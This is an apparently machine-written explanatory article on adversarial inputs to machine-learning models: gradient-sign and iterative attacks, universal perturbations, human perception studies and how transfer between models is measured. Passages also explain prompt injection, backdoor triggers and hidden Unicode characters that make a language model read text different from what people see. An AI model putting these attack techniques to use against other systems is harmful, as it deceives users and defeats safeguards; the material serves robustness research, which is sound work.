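# Adversarial Inputs That Look Normal to People, and Why They Often Fail to Transfer Between Models

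## What an adversarial input is and how one is made for a known model

An adversarial input is an image, a recording or a piece of text deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model produces a wrong output, while people notice nothing unusual. The usual term in the literature is "adversarial example". Typically, an attacker shifts the pixel values of a photograph by a few steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The photograph looks the same to a person, but an image-recognition model labels it as an unrelated object. The attacker usually computes the shift from the internal numbers of one particular model. Researchers say the altered photograph transfers if it also causes errors in other models.

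The problem predates modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two studies of spam filters in 2004. It became a large research field after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found it in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered a set of photographs very slightly, and AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every one of them "ostrich". In tests on handwritten digits, computed perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51%. Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar gradient-based method the same year.

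### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image classifier receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. It passes these numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, with simple non-linear functions in between, to produce a probability for every label. It then returns the label with the highest probability. The multipliers are the model's weights, and training sets their values.

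Training needs a measure of error, the loss. The usual choice for classifiers is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the correct label and $\theta$ the model's weights. The loss is about 0.1 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01. During training, a computer works out how the loss would change if each weight changed a little, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

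An attacker uses the same calculus but keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss would change if each *input value* changed a little. The result is the loss gradient, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, a list with one number per input value. Raising an input value slightly increases the loss if its entry is positive, and lowering it slightly does so if its entry is negative. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes all 150,528 entries in a single backward pass through the model.

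### The formal definition

Let $\delta$ be the perturbation, the list of changes that the attacker adds to the input, and let ε be the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make to any one value. An untargeted attack, which seeks any wrong answer, tries to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest single change in $\delta$, and $x+\delta$ must remain a valid image. A targeted attack seeks one particular wrong label $t$, so it maximises the probability of $t$, which amounts to

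$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, t)$$

The budget is a rough proxy for the requirement that people not notice the change. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) defined the problem for a general set of allowed perturbations, used the per-pixel limit in their own work, and called for better notions of perceptual similarity. A common budget for photographs is 8 steps out of 255.

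Loss is also only a proxy for what the attacker wants, which is a wrong label. The model can give one only if the probability of the correct label falls below one half, which puts the loss above 0.69. But with a thousand labels, the correct one can have a probability of 40% and still rank first. An attack can therefore raise the loss considerably and still fail. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) makes this point about every method it tests.

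Szegedy and colleagues had instead looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to minimise the weighted sum $c\,\|\delta\| + L(\theta, x+\delta, t)$ while searching for a suitable value of $c$. The method worked reliably but took many evaluations of the network for each image.

### One step along the signs of the gradient

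A year later a much cheaper method followed. Over a small enough distance any smooth function is nearly a straight line, so the loss after a perturbation is roughly

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \delta_i\, g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the $i$-th entry of the loss gradient. Each term of the sum depends on one input value only, and the attacker can maximise each on its own: push the value up by the full ε where $g_i$ is positive, and down by the full ε where it is negative. In one line,

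$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry and ignores its size. It can ignore size because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing a weakly sensitive pixel doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change a highly sensitive one.

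Image classifiers from 2014 were easy to fool. Changing each pixel by .007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, changing each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 gave a simple one-layer classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A deeper network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changes of this size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, changes of up to 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%.

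### A worked example

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the weakness needs nothing exotic and that an ordinary linear model already has it. Suppose a model computes one score from the 150,528 values of a photograph, each between 0 and 1:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

Every weight $w_i$ is either +0.001 or −0.001. The model outputs "dog" when the score is positive and "cat" when it is negative. The attacker has a photograph of a cat and a budget of ε = 8/255, about 0.031.

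The gradient of the score is the list of weights itself. The best perturbation thus adds 8/255 wherever the weight is positive and subtracts 8/255 wherever it is negative. Each of the 150,528 products then has the same sign, and they add up:

$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 4.7$$

Now let the attacker choose every sign by tossing a coin. The perturbation is exactly as large at every pixel, but about half of the products are positive and half are negative, and they nearly cancel. What remains typically grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

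$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.012$$

Suppose the photograph starts with a score of −2, which is a 12% probability of "dog" under the standard logistic formula. The aligned perturbation raises the score to 2.7 and the probability to 94%, while the random perturbation leaves the probability at 12%. The aligned perturbation would have slightly less effect on a real photograph, because pixels that are already fully black or white cannot always move by the whole budget. To match the aligned perturbation, random noise would have to be about 388 times as large, or about 3,100 steps on a 255-step scale.

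The perturbation changes the score only to the extent that its signs match those of this model's weights. If a share $p$ of the signs match, the score moves by $4.7 \times (2p - 1)$, which is zero at 50%, about 0.9 at 60%, and about 2.4 at 75%. The model's label changes from cat to dog only when the share passes roughly 71%. A perturbation computed for a different linear model, whose weights shared 60% of their signs with this one, would therefore have failed.

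Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient-sign method to attack a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. With a budget of 0.25, they raised its error to 99%. For this kind of model, the method finds the most damaging change the budget allows. They also tested two defenses on a neural network. The network misread 89.4% of adversarial digits after ordinary training, 86.2% after training on digits with random noise of the same size, and 17.9% after training on adversarial digits.

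The square root in the example holds generally for linear classifiers. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that random noise must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change such a classifier's output, where $d$ is the number of inputs. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the result to an attacker who can search only within $m$ randomly chosen directions, for whom the factor shrinks to $\sqrt{d/m}$. An attacker limited to 1% of the directions therefore needs a perturbation about ten times the smallest possible one, which may still go unnoticed in a complex image. For neural networks, the evidence is experimental as well as theoretical. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), random perturbations changed a label only after many attempts, and only when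 they were far larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation for the same image.

In the example, the weights are fixed, so the network's weakness grows in proportion to the size of the image. Networks usually start training with smaller weights where there are more inputs to add up, which slows this growth. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for many common designs, before training begins, the effect of a small aligned perturbation grows with $\sqrt{d}$, so quadrupling the number of pixels would double it. Tests on trained networks of many designs, in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), confirm that adversarial inputs become easier to construct as the number of inputs rises. It is still unknown whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the way people build neural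 networks.

### Many small steps

Deep networks stop being approximately linear over shorter distances than the early account supposed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives an exact count of the bends in a network's output along a line through its input space. It reports bends between images and their adversarial versions, where there would be none if the linear account were literally true, and significantly more bends in the gradient-sign direction than in random ones. This is evidence against the claim that networks are locally linear over the whole distance of an attack. It doesn't contradict the argument that many small aligned changes add up, but it does mean that a gradient computed at the original image soon becomes inaccurate as the image changes.

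The remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again, and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this as the basic iterative method, and the name in general use now is projected gradient descent:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 8, a pixel that started at 100 can end between 92 and 108, and one that started at 3 can end between 0 and 11. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the label $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

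Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the Inception v3 classifier. A single step that changed each pixel by at most 2 out of 255 cut accuracy in half. Accuracy barely fell further as this limit rose to 32, and it approached zero only as the limit neared 128, where people could no longer recognise the pictures either. The repeated method, which moved each pixel by 1 at a time, lowered accuracy more than the single step at limits below 48 and left the content of the image intact.

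Mądry and colleagues added a random starting point within the budget and measured how much the extra computation strengthens the attack. Their target was a CIFAR-10 network hardened by adversarial training, which means training on adversarial inputs with their correct labels. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. At a budget of 8, a single gradient-sign step lowered that to 56.1%, seven smaller steps to 50.0%, and twenty to 45.8%. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images. The perturbations it found were very different from one another, often nearly at right angles, yet the final losses were almost the same. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better, and the attack, projected gradient descent, became a standard test of a model's robustness. The finding also means that a great many perturbations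 work about equally well on a single model, and the procedure does not favour the ones that would also work on other models.

### Chosen labels and universal perturbations

On ImageNet, an untargeted attack often produces an uninteresting mistake, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also targeted the label the model considered least likely for each picture, so that a dog might be classified as an aeroplane. In their experiments, this attack made the model misclassify most images even with fairly small perturbations. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* finds that the difference in size between targeted and untargeted perturbations is small and shrinks further as the number of input dimensions grows. These results concern attacks with full access to the model. Targeted attacks also work on sound. Vassilev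 and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Wagner, who took an existing recording and made a very similar one that a speech-recognition model transcribed as any text they chose.

All the perturbations so far belong to one image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern $v$ that changes the label of most images when the attacker adds it to them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, required that

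$$\|v\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_x\big[f(x+v) \ne f(x)\big] \ge 1-\gamma$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's label for image $x$ and γ is the share of images on which the pattern may fail. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that would change it, adds this to the pattern, and trims the result back to the budget. It makes several passes until the pattern works on enough of the set.

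With 10,000 training images and a limit of 10 out of 255 on the change to each pixel value, the patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new images, depending on which of six networks was the target. Even 500 training images, fewer than one for each of the thousand labels, were enough to make a pattern that worked on more than 30% of new images for GoogLeNet. The networks often gave the altured images one of a few dominant labels, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected occupy large regions of the space of possible images. A universal perturbation is therefore less closely fitted to any one image than an ordinary perturbation is, though the attacker still computes it from the boundaries of a particular network.

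### What the attacker knows

Everything above assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the target model's weights and can compute its gradients. Vassilev and colleagues define the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and call the assumption very strong. It is mainly used to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights and often knows little beyond what an ordinary user sees. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. In these, the attacker might know the model's design but not its weights.

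An attacker who doesn't have the model's weights can't compute its gradient directly and needs a substitute. In a query attack, the attacker repeatedly queries the target model and uses its outputs to improve the input. Another option is to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, which the attacker can inspect, and hope that it transfers to the target. In an early comparison of attacks with and without the target's gradients, Mądry and colleagues tested the seven-step attack on their hardened CIFAR-10 network. The network kept 50.0% accuracy when they used its own gradients, and 64.2% when they computed the attack on a separately trained network with the same design and training method.

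### Poisoned data, prompt injection and hard inputs

Data poisoning and backdoor attacks cause failures that look similar from outside. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies examples in the training data, which makes the resulting model defective. An adversarial input leaves the model as it is and changes only what it receives after training. Backdoor attacks combine the two. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data, such as a small white square, and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the planted behaviour. The pattern works because the attacker helped shape the weights, whereas the perturbations described above exploit weights produced by training that the attacker did not tamper with.

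Prompt injection concerns language models, which receive an application's instructions and outside material as one stretch of text. An attacker who controls part of that material, such as a web page the model will read, can add a competing instruction in plain words that a person would also understand. The attacker needs no gradient, and the attack depends on the meaning of the words rather than the signs of particular weights. Prompt injection can still overlap with gradient-based attacks, since attackers can also use gradients to compute strings of text or to hide an instruction in the pixels of an image.

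Not every deliberate alteration involves a gradient. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 of these as adversarial, and found that the attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images. Such inputs meet the broad definition of an adversarial input, but alignment between the changes and the model's weights does not explain their effect.

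Naturally hard inputs involve no attacker. A model may misclassify a blurred photograph or an animal at an odd angle, and people may struggle with them too. Vassilev and colleagues leave such ordinary inaccuracy outside the field. Szegedy and colleagues thought a test set would rarely or never contain adversarial inputs, so a good test score offers little assurance against them. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained in the ordinary way classified 99.2% of its test images correctly, but only 6.4% after the images were altered by one gradient-sign step with a budget of 0.3.

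## What it means for an input to look normal to people

Papers often call adversarial inputs "imperceptible", but the word can refer to three different conditions. A change is *invisible* if people can't find it even with the original beside it. An input is *inconspicuous* if someone without the original takes it for an ordinary image, recording or text. Its *meaning is unchanged* if people still label or understand it as they did the original, even if they can see the alteration. An invisible change meets all three conditions, but a visible one may meet only one of the other two. For example, a photograph covered in coloured speckle is conspicuous but may still clearly show a dog, while a skilful edit that replaces the dog with a cat is inconspicuous but changes the meaning. Most attackers need only an inconspicuous input, because the people who see it, such as content moderators or drivers,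 don't have the original to compare it with.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, do not require adversarial inputs to be imperceptible. They argue that such a requirement would make it impossible to create one for people, because changing how a person classifies an image also changes what that person perceives. They count an image as misclassified when its label differs from the one people gave the unaltered version, and they assume that a small perturbation does not change the true class.

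Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, define two of the conditions in terms that researchers can measure. Let $m(x)$ be the label that people most often give image $x$, and let $R_H(x)$ be a person's rating of the image, from −2 for "definitely modified" to +2 for "definitely real". An altered image $x'$ keeps its meaning if

$$m(x') = m(x)$$

and altered images are inconspicuous if

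$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\,\big| \le \Delta$$

Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2. Their participants rate single images and may never see an altered image's original, so the ratings do not test whether the change is invisible. A direct test would be to show people both versions and ask which one is altered. If the change is invisible, they will be right about half the time.

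### Pixel budgets and what people notice

A pixel budget limits the size of each change, but visibility also depends on the pattern. Adding 8 to every value in a photograph brightens it slightly, and few people would notice. Adding 8 to some pixels and subtracting 8 from their neighbours uses the same budget but produces grain, which is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left doesn't visibly change it, but values along a sharp edge between black and white change by up to 255. Elsayed and colleagues note that small changes can look larger in dark regions.

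Other simple distances have the same weakness. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, list three common ones: the number of altered pixels, the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the largest single change, which a pixel budget limits. They call the choice of measure an open question.

On a plain grey wall with a pixel value of 128, a budget of 4 lets neighbouring pixels vary between 124 and 132, and a budget of 32 lets them vary between 96 and 160. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured how often people notice such changes. They recruited 330 people online, showed each of them 50 pictures of birds, and asked whether each picture was altered. The pictures came from ten photographs, each shown unaltered and with budgets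 of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations, but spotted most of those at 4 and over 80% of those at 8. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that a budget of 8, a common choice in research, may be too noticeable for a truly successful attack.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower detection rates for its own attack, which targets commercial models that answer questions about images. Participants viewed 25 altered and 25 unaltered images. At a budget of 8, they identified 27.4% of the altered images and wrongly flagged about 7% of the unaltered ones. At a budget of 16, those figures were 42% and about 2%.

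The two studies' results differ sharply at a budget of 8, possibly in part because of their designs. Redgrave and Czajka's participants saw five versions of every bird, so they could compare them from memory. The studies also used different attacks, and the attack by Zhao and colleagues changes pixel values by only about 6 steps on average at a limit of 8.

A second experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows how much the visibility of changes depends on the attack, even at a fixed budget. Ten participants saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16, and selected the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% of those from SSA-CWA, and 30% and 32% of those from the other two. Because every image was altered and participants could choose only half, these figures rank the attacks but don't measure how many altered images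 people would detect. The average size of the changes doesn't fully explain the ranking. SSA-CWA changed each value by about 15 steps on average, slightly more than AnyAttack's 14, but its images looked less altered.

At a limit of 32, the perturbation is plainly visible. Elsayed and colleagues chose this limit because they wanted a strong effect and judged that people with enough time would still recognise the object.

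### Perceptual measures

Researchers also use measures that are meant to track human vision more closely. The simplest, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, only restates the typical size of the change on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{r}$$

Here $r$ is the root-mean-square change, the square root of the average squared change. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* treats a change as imperceptible if its score is above 40 decibels, which requires an $r$ below about 2.5 steps. If every value moves by the full budget, the score is 42 decibels at a budget of 2, 36 at 4, 30 at 8, 24 at 16 and 18 at 32. Only the budget of 2 scores above 40, which fits Redgrave and Czajka's results.

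The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of the original and altered images, so it can distinguish uniform brightening from grainy noise. Learned measures such as LPIPS compare the numbers that a neural network computes internally for each image. They can rate a slightly shifted image as similar to the original even when the pixel distance is large, but they are neural networks themselves, so they may also be vulnerable to attack.

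Fazlija and colleagues tested how well such measures agree with people. They studied six attacks without a pixel budget. Three recolour parts of a photograph, and three alter it with diffusion models, a type of image generator. Each of 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 altered images. The researchers tested whether the data could rule out a gap larger than 0.2 points between the ratings of real and altered images, because failing to find a difference would not prove that people see none. They could not rule out such a gap for any of the six attacks.

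The least noticeable attack, AdvPP, still had a gap of 1.1 points, and it fooled the target classifier on only 8% of images. A recolouring attack called NCF succeeded on 92%, with a gap of 2.7 points. The target had been hardened by adversarial training, which may have forced the attacks to make cruder changes than an ordinary classifier would require.

People rated images altered by the NCF attack as the most obviously modified, yet the automated measures, taken together, ranked them best. Fazlija and colleagues also compared human ratings with 15 measures that score an altered image against its original. The most consistent of these, TOPIQ, rarely had a rank correlation above 0.3 with the ratings, and for three of the attacks the correlation was close to zero. A good score on a perceptual measure is therefore weak evidence that an image looks normal to people.

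Attackers can improve the pattern of the noise. Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026) describes a method that matches the noise to the mix of coarse and fine detail in the original image. The resulting perturbations look more natural than those from existing methods, which often leave noise that is easy to detect.

### Stickers, gibberish and noise

Many attacks have no pixel budget, or don't involve images at all. The table shows which conditions typical examples meet.

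| Input | Invisible beside the original | Inconspicuous without it | Meaning unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, budget of 2 | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Photograph, budget of 16 | No | Depends on the attack | Usually |
| Recoloured or regenerated photograph | No | Not in tests so far | Usually |
| Stickers on a road sign | No | If they pass for graffiti | Yes |
| Gibberish added to a request | No | No | Yes |
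| Synonym substitution | No | If it reads naturally | Sometimes |
| Look-alike characters | Depends on the font | Yes | Yes |
| Invisible characters | Yes, on an ordinary screen | Yes | Yes |
| Sound heard as noise | No original | Depends on the setting | No original |

A driver can see stickers on a stop sign and still know to stop, and the attack relies on the driver dismissing them as graffiti or wear. Digital attacks can also confine a visible change to a small area. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) describes one that makes a classifier label a daisy as a jaguar by altering only 2% of the pixels, near the edge of the picture. Such changes meet the meaning condition because they don't cover the main object.

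Gibberish added to a written request looks strange to any reader, but the request remains clear. Such an input is not normal in the usual sense, although it exploits the same kind of weakness in a model as inputs that do look normal.

Noise that a speech-recognition system transcribes as a command is a harder case, because there may be no original recording and so no meaning to preserve. The equivalent in images is a "fooling image", a meaningless pattern that a classifier labels as a familiar object, such as coloured static that it labels as a robin. People would not recognise anything in these inputs, and would overlook them only where they expect noise, as on a badly tuned radio.

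### Synonyms and hidden characters in text

A word can't be changed by a few steps out of 255, as a pixel value can, so a synonym attack replaces words with near-synonyms until the model's label changes. Anyone with the original can see each replacement, but a reader without it may notice nothing if the sentence still sounds natural. The replacements can still change the meaning. Replacing "film" with "movie" in a review makes little difference, but replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" can turn a complaint into praise, and a model that then changes its label from negative to positive may be right. Limiting the number of replaced words doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same, just as limiting pixel changes doesn't guarantee that an image looks the same to people.

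Attacks on character encoding come much closer to being invisible. Computers store each character as a Unicode number, and software draws the matching shape on the screen. A language model that receives text works from the numbers, while people see only the shapes. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same in many fonts but have different numbers.

Boucher and colleagues exploited this difference in 2022 to mislead a range of language-processing systems. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains that their attack disrupts the step that splits text into the units a model can process. When a character is missing from the model's vocabulary, the model receives an "unknown" marker or the wrong word fragments. The attacker needs no gradient and instead searches by trial and error, keeping the changes that most reduce the model's score for the correct answer, up to a set number. When *Fact-Saboteurs*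 applied the method to evidence used to check factual claims, the search often changed names and main verbs, the words a claim depends on.

The attack uses four kinds of characters. Look-alikes replace ordinary letters, and invisible characters sit between letters. Deletion characters remove text from the display but not from the stored string. Reordering characters change the direction in which software displays text. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), which applies the method to computer code, gives an example in which the attacker stores a passage backwards and adds a control character that makes it appear in the right order to a person. The model still receives the reversed string.

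Look-alike characters are easier to notice than invisible ones. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) notes that, depending on the font, small differences often show when the two characters are side by side, but readers usually can't compare them that way. Software can find both look-alike and invisible characters by checking the number stored for each character.

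*Invisible Threats* (2023) cites earlier work in which invisible characters made Google Translate and other commercial tools give wrong results. Most popular language models can now identify many look-alike characters and substitute the originals, according to *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026). The researchers had to search for exceptions by asking the models about individual characters. They found a version of "7" that people read easily but most of the models did not recognise.

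### Whether perturbations affect people

Elsayed and colleagues tested with 38 participants whether perturbations that look like meaningless noise can still push people towards a particular answer. They computed the perturbations on ten image classifiers at once, after adding a layer that imitates the blurring in human peripheral vision. Participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The brief display was meant to limit the brain's slower feedback processes and make small effects measurable.

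Lower accuracy alone could mean that the perturbations had just degraded the images. The researchers therefore showed participants the same images with only the perturbation flipped upside down. The flipped perturbation changed the labels given by two other classifiers less than 1.5% of the time. Participants made more mistakes with the original perturbation than with the flipped one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by several of the same researchers, reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points for an experiment of this design.

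Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures for which both labels were wrong, such as an aeroplane when the choices were "cat" and "dog". Participants chose the perturbation's target label more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than blur the picture. But this test used a larger perturbation budget than the others (40 rather than 32), and people with unlimited time generally still recognised the objects.

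Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can guess the label a machine gave to an adversarial image. In their first experiment, 200 participants saw 48 fooling images and chose between the machine's label and a random alternative. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. In another experiment, participants looked at handwritten digits that a network had misclassified and guessed the label the network had given. Zhou and Firestone report that 89% of participants did better than chance.

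That last figure measures how many people beat chance, not how often they agreed with the machine. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the results and found that participants' guesses about the digits matched the machine's label only 16% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. When participants chose from 48 labels for the fooling images, they agreed with the machine about 10% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

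Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were guessing from simple features such as colour. A network had labelled one fooling image, which contained a bright orange curve, "volcano". Participants chose between "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and "volcano", all of which could fit. Across ten images with similarly plausible alternatives, agreement with the network was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. With random alternatives, it was 49.8%. People can often rule out labels that clearly don't fit, but this is far from classifying images the way the network does. The results also provide little evidence about whether a perturbation affects people who aren't trying to guess the network's label.

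In the strongest test by Veerabadran and colleagues, 389 participants compared two altered versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked. They judged how the images looked to them, rather than guessing how a machine would label them. One version was altered to push classifiers towards a label such as "cat", the other towards a label such as "truck". When asked which looked more like a cat, participants tended to choose the "cat" version, and when asked about trucks, they tended to choose the other. A general preference for the cleaner picture can't explain this, because their choices from the same pair changed with the question.

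The effect appeared even at a budget of 2, but it was small. Participants made the predicted choice in 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. A neural network that was not used to make the perturbations did so in 85.3%. When asked to classify single images, people made few mistakes even at a budget of 16. These results contradict the claim that such perturbations have no effect on people. They suggest that people usually still classify the image correctly, but that the perturbation slightly biases their choices in the direction of the attack when the picture gives them no better reason to choose.

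Perturbations computed on classifiers hardened by adversarial training can affect people much more than those computed on ordinary classifiers. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared the two. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. At a Euclidean distance of up to 30, perturbations from the ordinary classifier hardly changed their answers, but those from one of the hardened classifiers changed about 90% of them. When the perturbations were aimed at a category the researchers had picked in advance, participants chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The results were largely the same when images were shown for up to 800 milliseconds.

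A distance of 30 is small compared with the typical distance between two natural photographs, but for images of this size it means a root-mean-square change of about 20 steps out of 255. That is far more than the budget of 2 at which Veerabadran and colleagues found an effect. It also changes what people see. If most people now call a picture of a dog a cat, a classifier that agrees with them has not made an obvious mistake, and the picture fails the test that its meaning stay the same.

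People and neural networks recognise images in only partly similar ways, even at short viewing times. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) compared which images are hard for people and for networks to recognise, and traced differences to the early stages of vision. This weakens the assumption that human vision works like a simple neural network when an image is shown briefly enough.

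People also disagree with one another about what an image shows. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes an experiment with nearly 20,000 digits generated close to the boundaries between a network's categories. The researchers used answers from 246 people who passed attention checks to build a collection of digits that different people read differently. Such images may have no single human label against which to judge a model's answer.

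## What transfer is and how it is measured

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, give a formal definition of transfer for a single input. Let $x$ be the original image, $x'$ the altered one, $f_S$ the surrogate and $f_T$ the target. The input transfers if both models change their answers:

$$f_S(x') \ne f_S(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f_T(x') \ne f_T(x)$$

Targeted transfer also requires both models to give the altered image the same wrong label, so that $f_T(x') = f_S(x')$.

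The transfer rate describes a whole set of inputs. If $P$ altered inputs fool the surrogate and $Q$ of those also fool the target, the rate is

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{Q}{P}$$

Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, call this the fooling rate and describe it as the most popular measure. They count an answer as wrong if it differs from the correct label, whereas Katzir and Elovici compare it with the model's answer before the attack. The difference matters when the target model misclassifies the original input. If it labels a photograph of a wolf "husky" both before and after the attack, the attack hasn't changed the label, but a comparison with the correct label still counts it as a success.

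### One experiment, three results

Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 photographs to make a surrogate model label them "teapot", and succeeds with 900. The attacker then shows those 900 to the target model, which gives 180 of them a different label from the one it gave the originals. The target labels only 18 of the altered photographs "teapot". As a check, the attacker adds random noise of the same size to the 900 originals, and the target changes its label for 45.

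| What the researcher reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any changed answer | 180 / 900 | 20% |
| Changed answers beyond those from noise | (180 − 45) / 900 | 15 points |
| The intended label | 18 / 900 | 2% |

All three results are correct. The 20% is the ordinary transfer rate for an untargeted attack. Subtracting the noise result from it gives an estimate of how much of the effect comes from the computed pattern rather than from general damage to the image. The 2% matters to an attacker who needs one particular answer, such as someone trying to pass as a specific employee. A researcher could also divide by all 1,000 photographs, which would lower the 20% to 18% if the target's answers to the other 100 stayed the same.

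### The source-by-target matrix

Researchers who test several models usually report the results in a matrix. Each row stands for the model on which they computed the inputs, and each column for the model on which they tested them. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used four image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Two were copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, the third was a variant with a different non-linear function, and the fourth was the newer Inception v4. These are their transfer rates, in per cent, for a single gradient-sign step with a budget of 16 out of 255:

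| Computed on | Tested on v3, copy A | Tested on v3, copy B | Tested on v3 variant | Tested on v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v3, copy A | 100 | 56 | 58 | 47 |
| v3, copy B | 58 | 100 | 59 | 51 |
| v3 variant | 56 | 58 | 100 | 52 |
| v4 | 50 | 54 | 52 | 100 |

The diagonal is 100 because the researchers kept only inputs that fooled the model in that row. Even between two copies of one design, more than 40% of the inputs failed to transfer. The matrix need not be symmetric. Inputs from copy A fooled v4 47% of the time, while inputs from v4 fooled copy A 50% of the time. That gap could be due to chance, since each row uses fewer than 700 images, but Katzir and Elovici cite other work in which swapping surrogate and target did change the rate.

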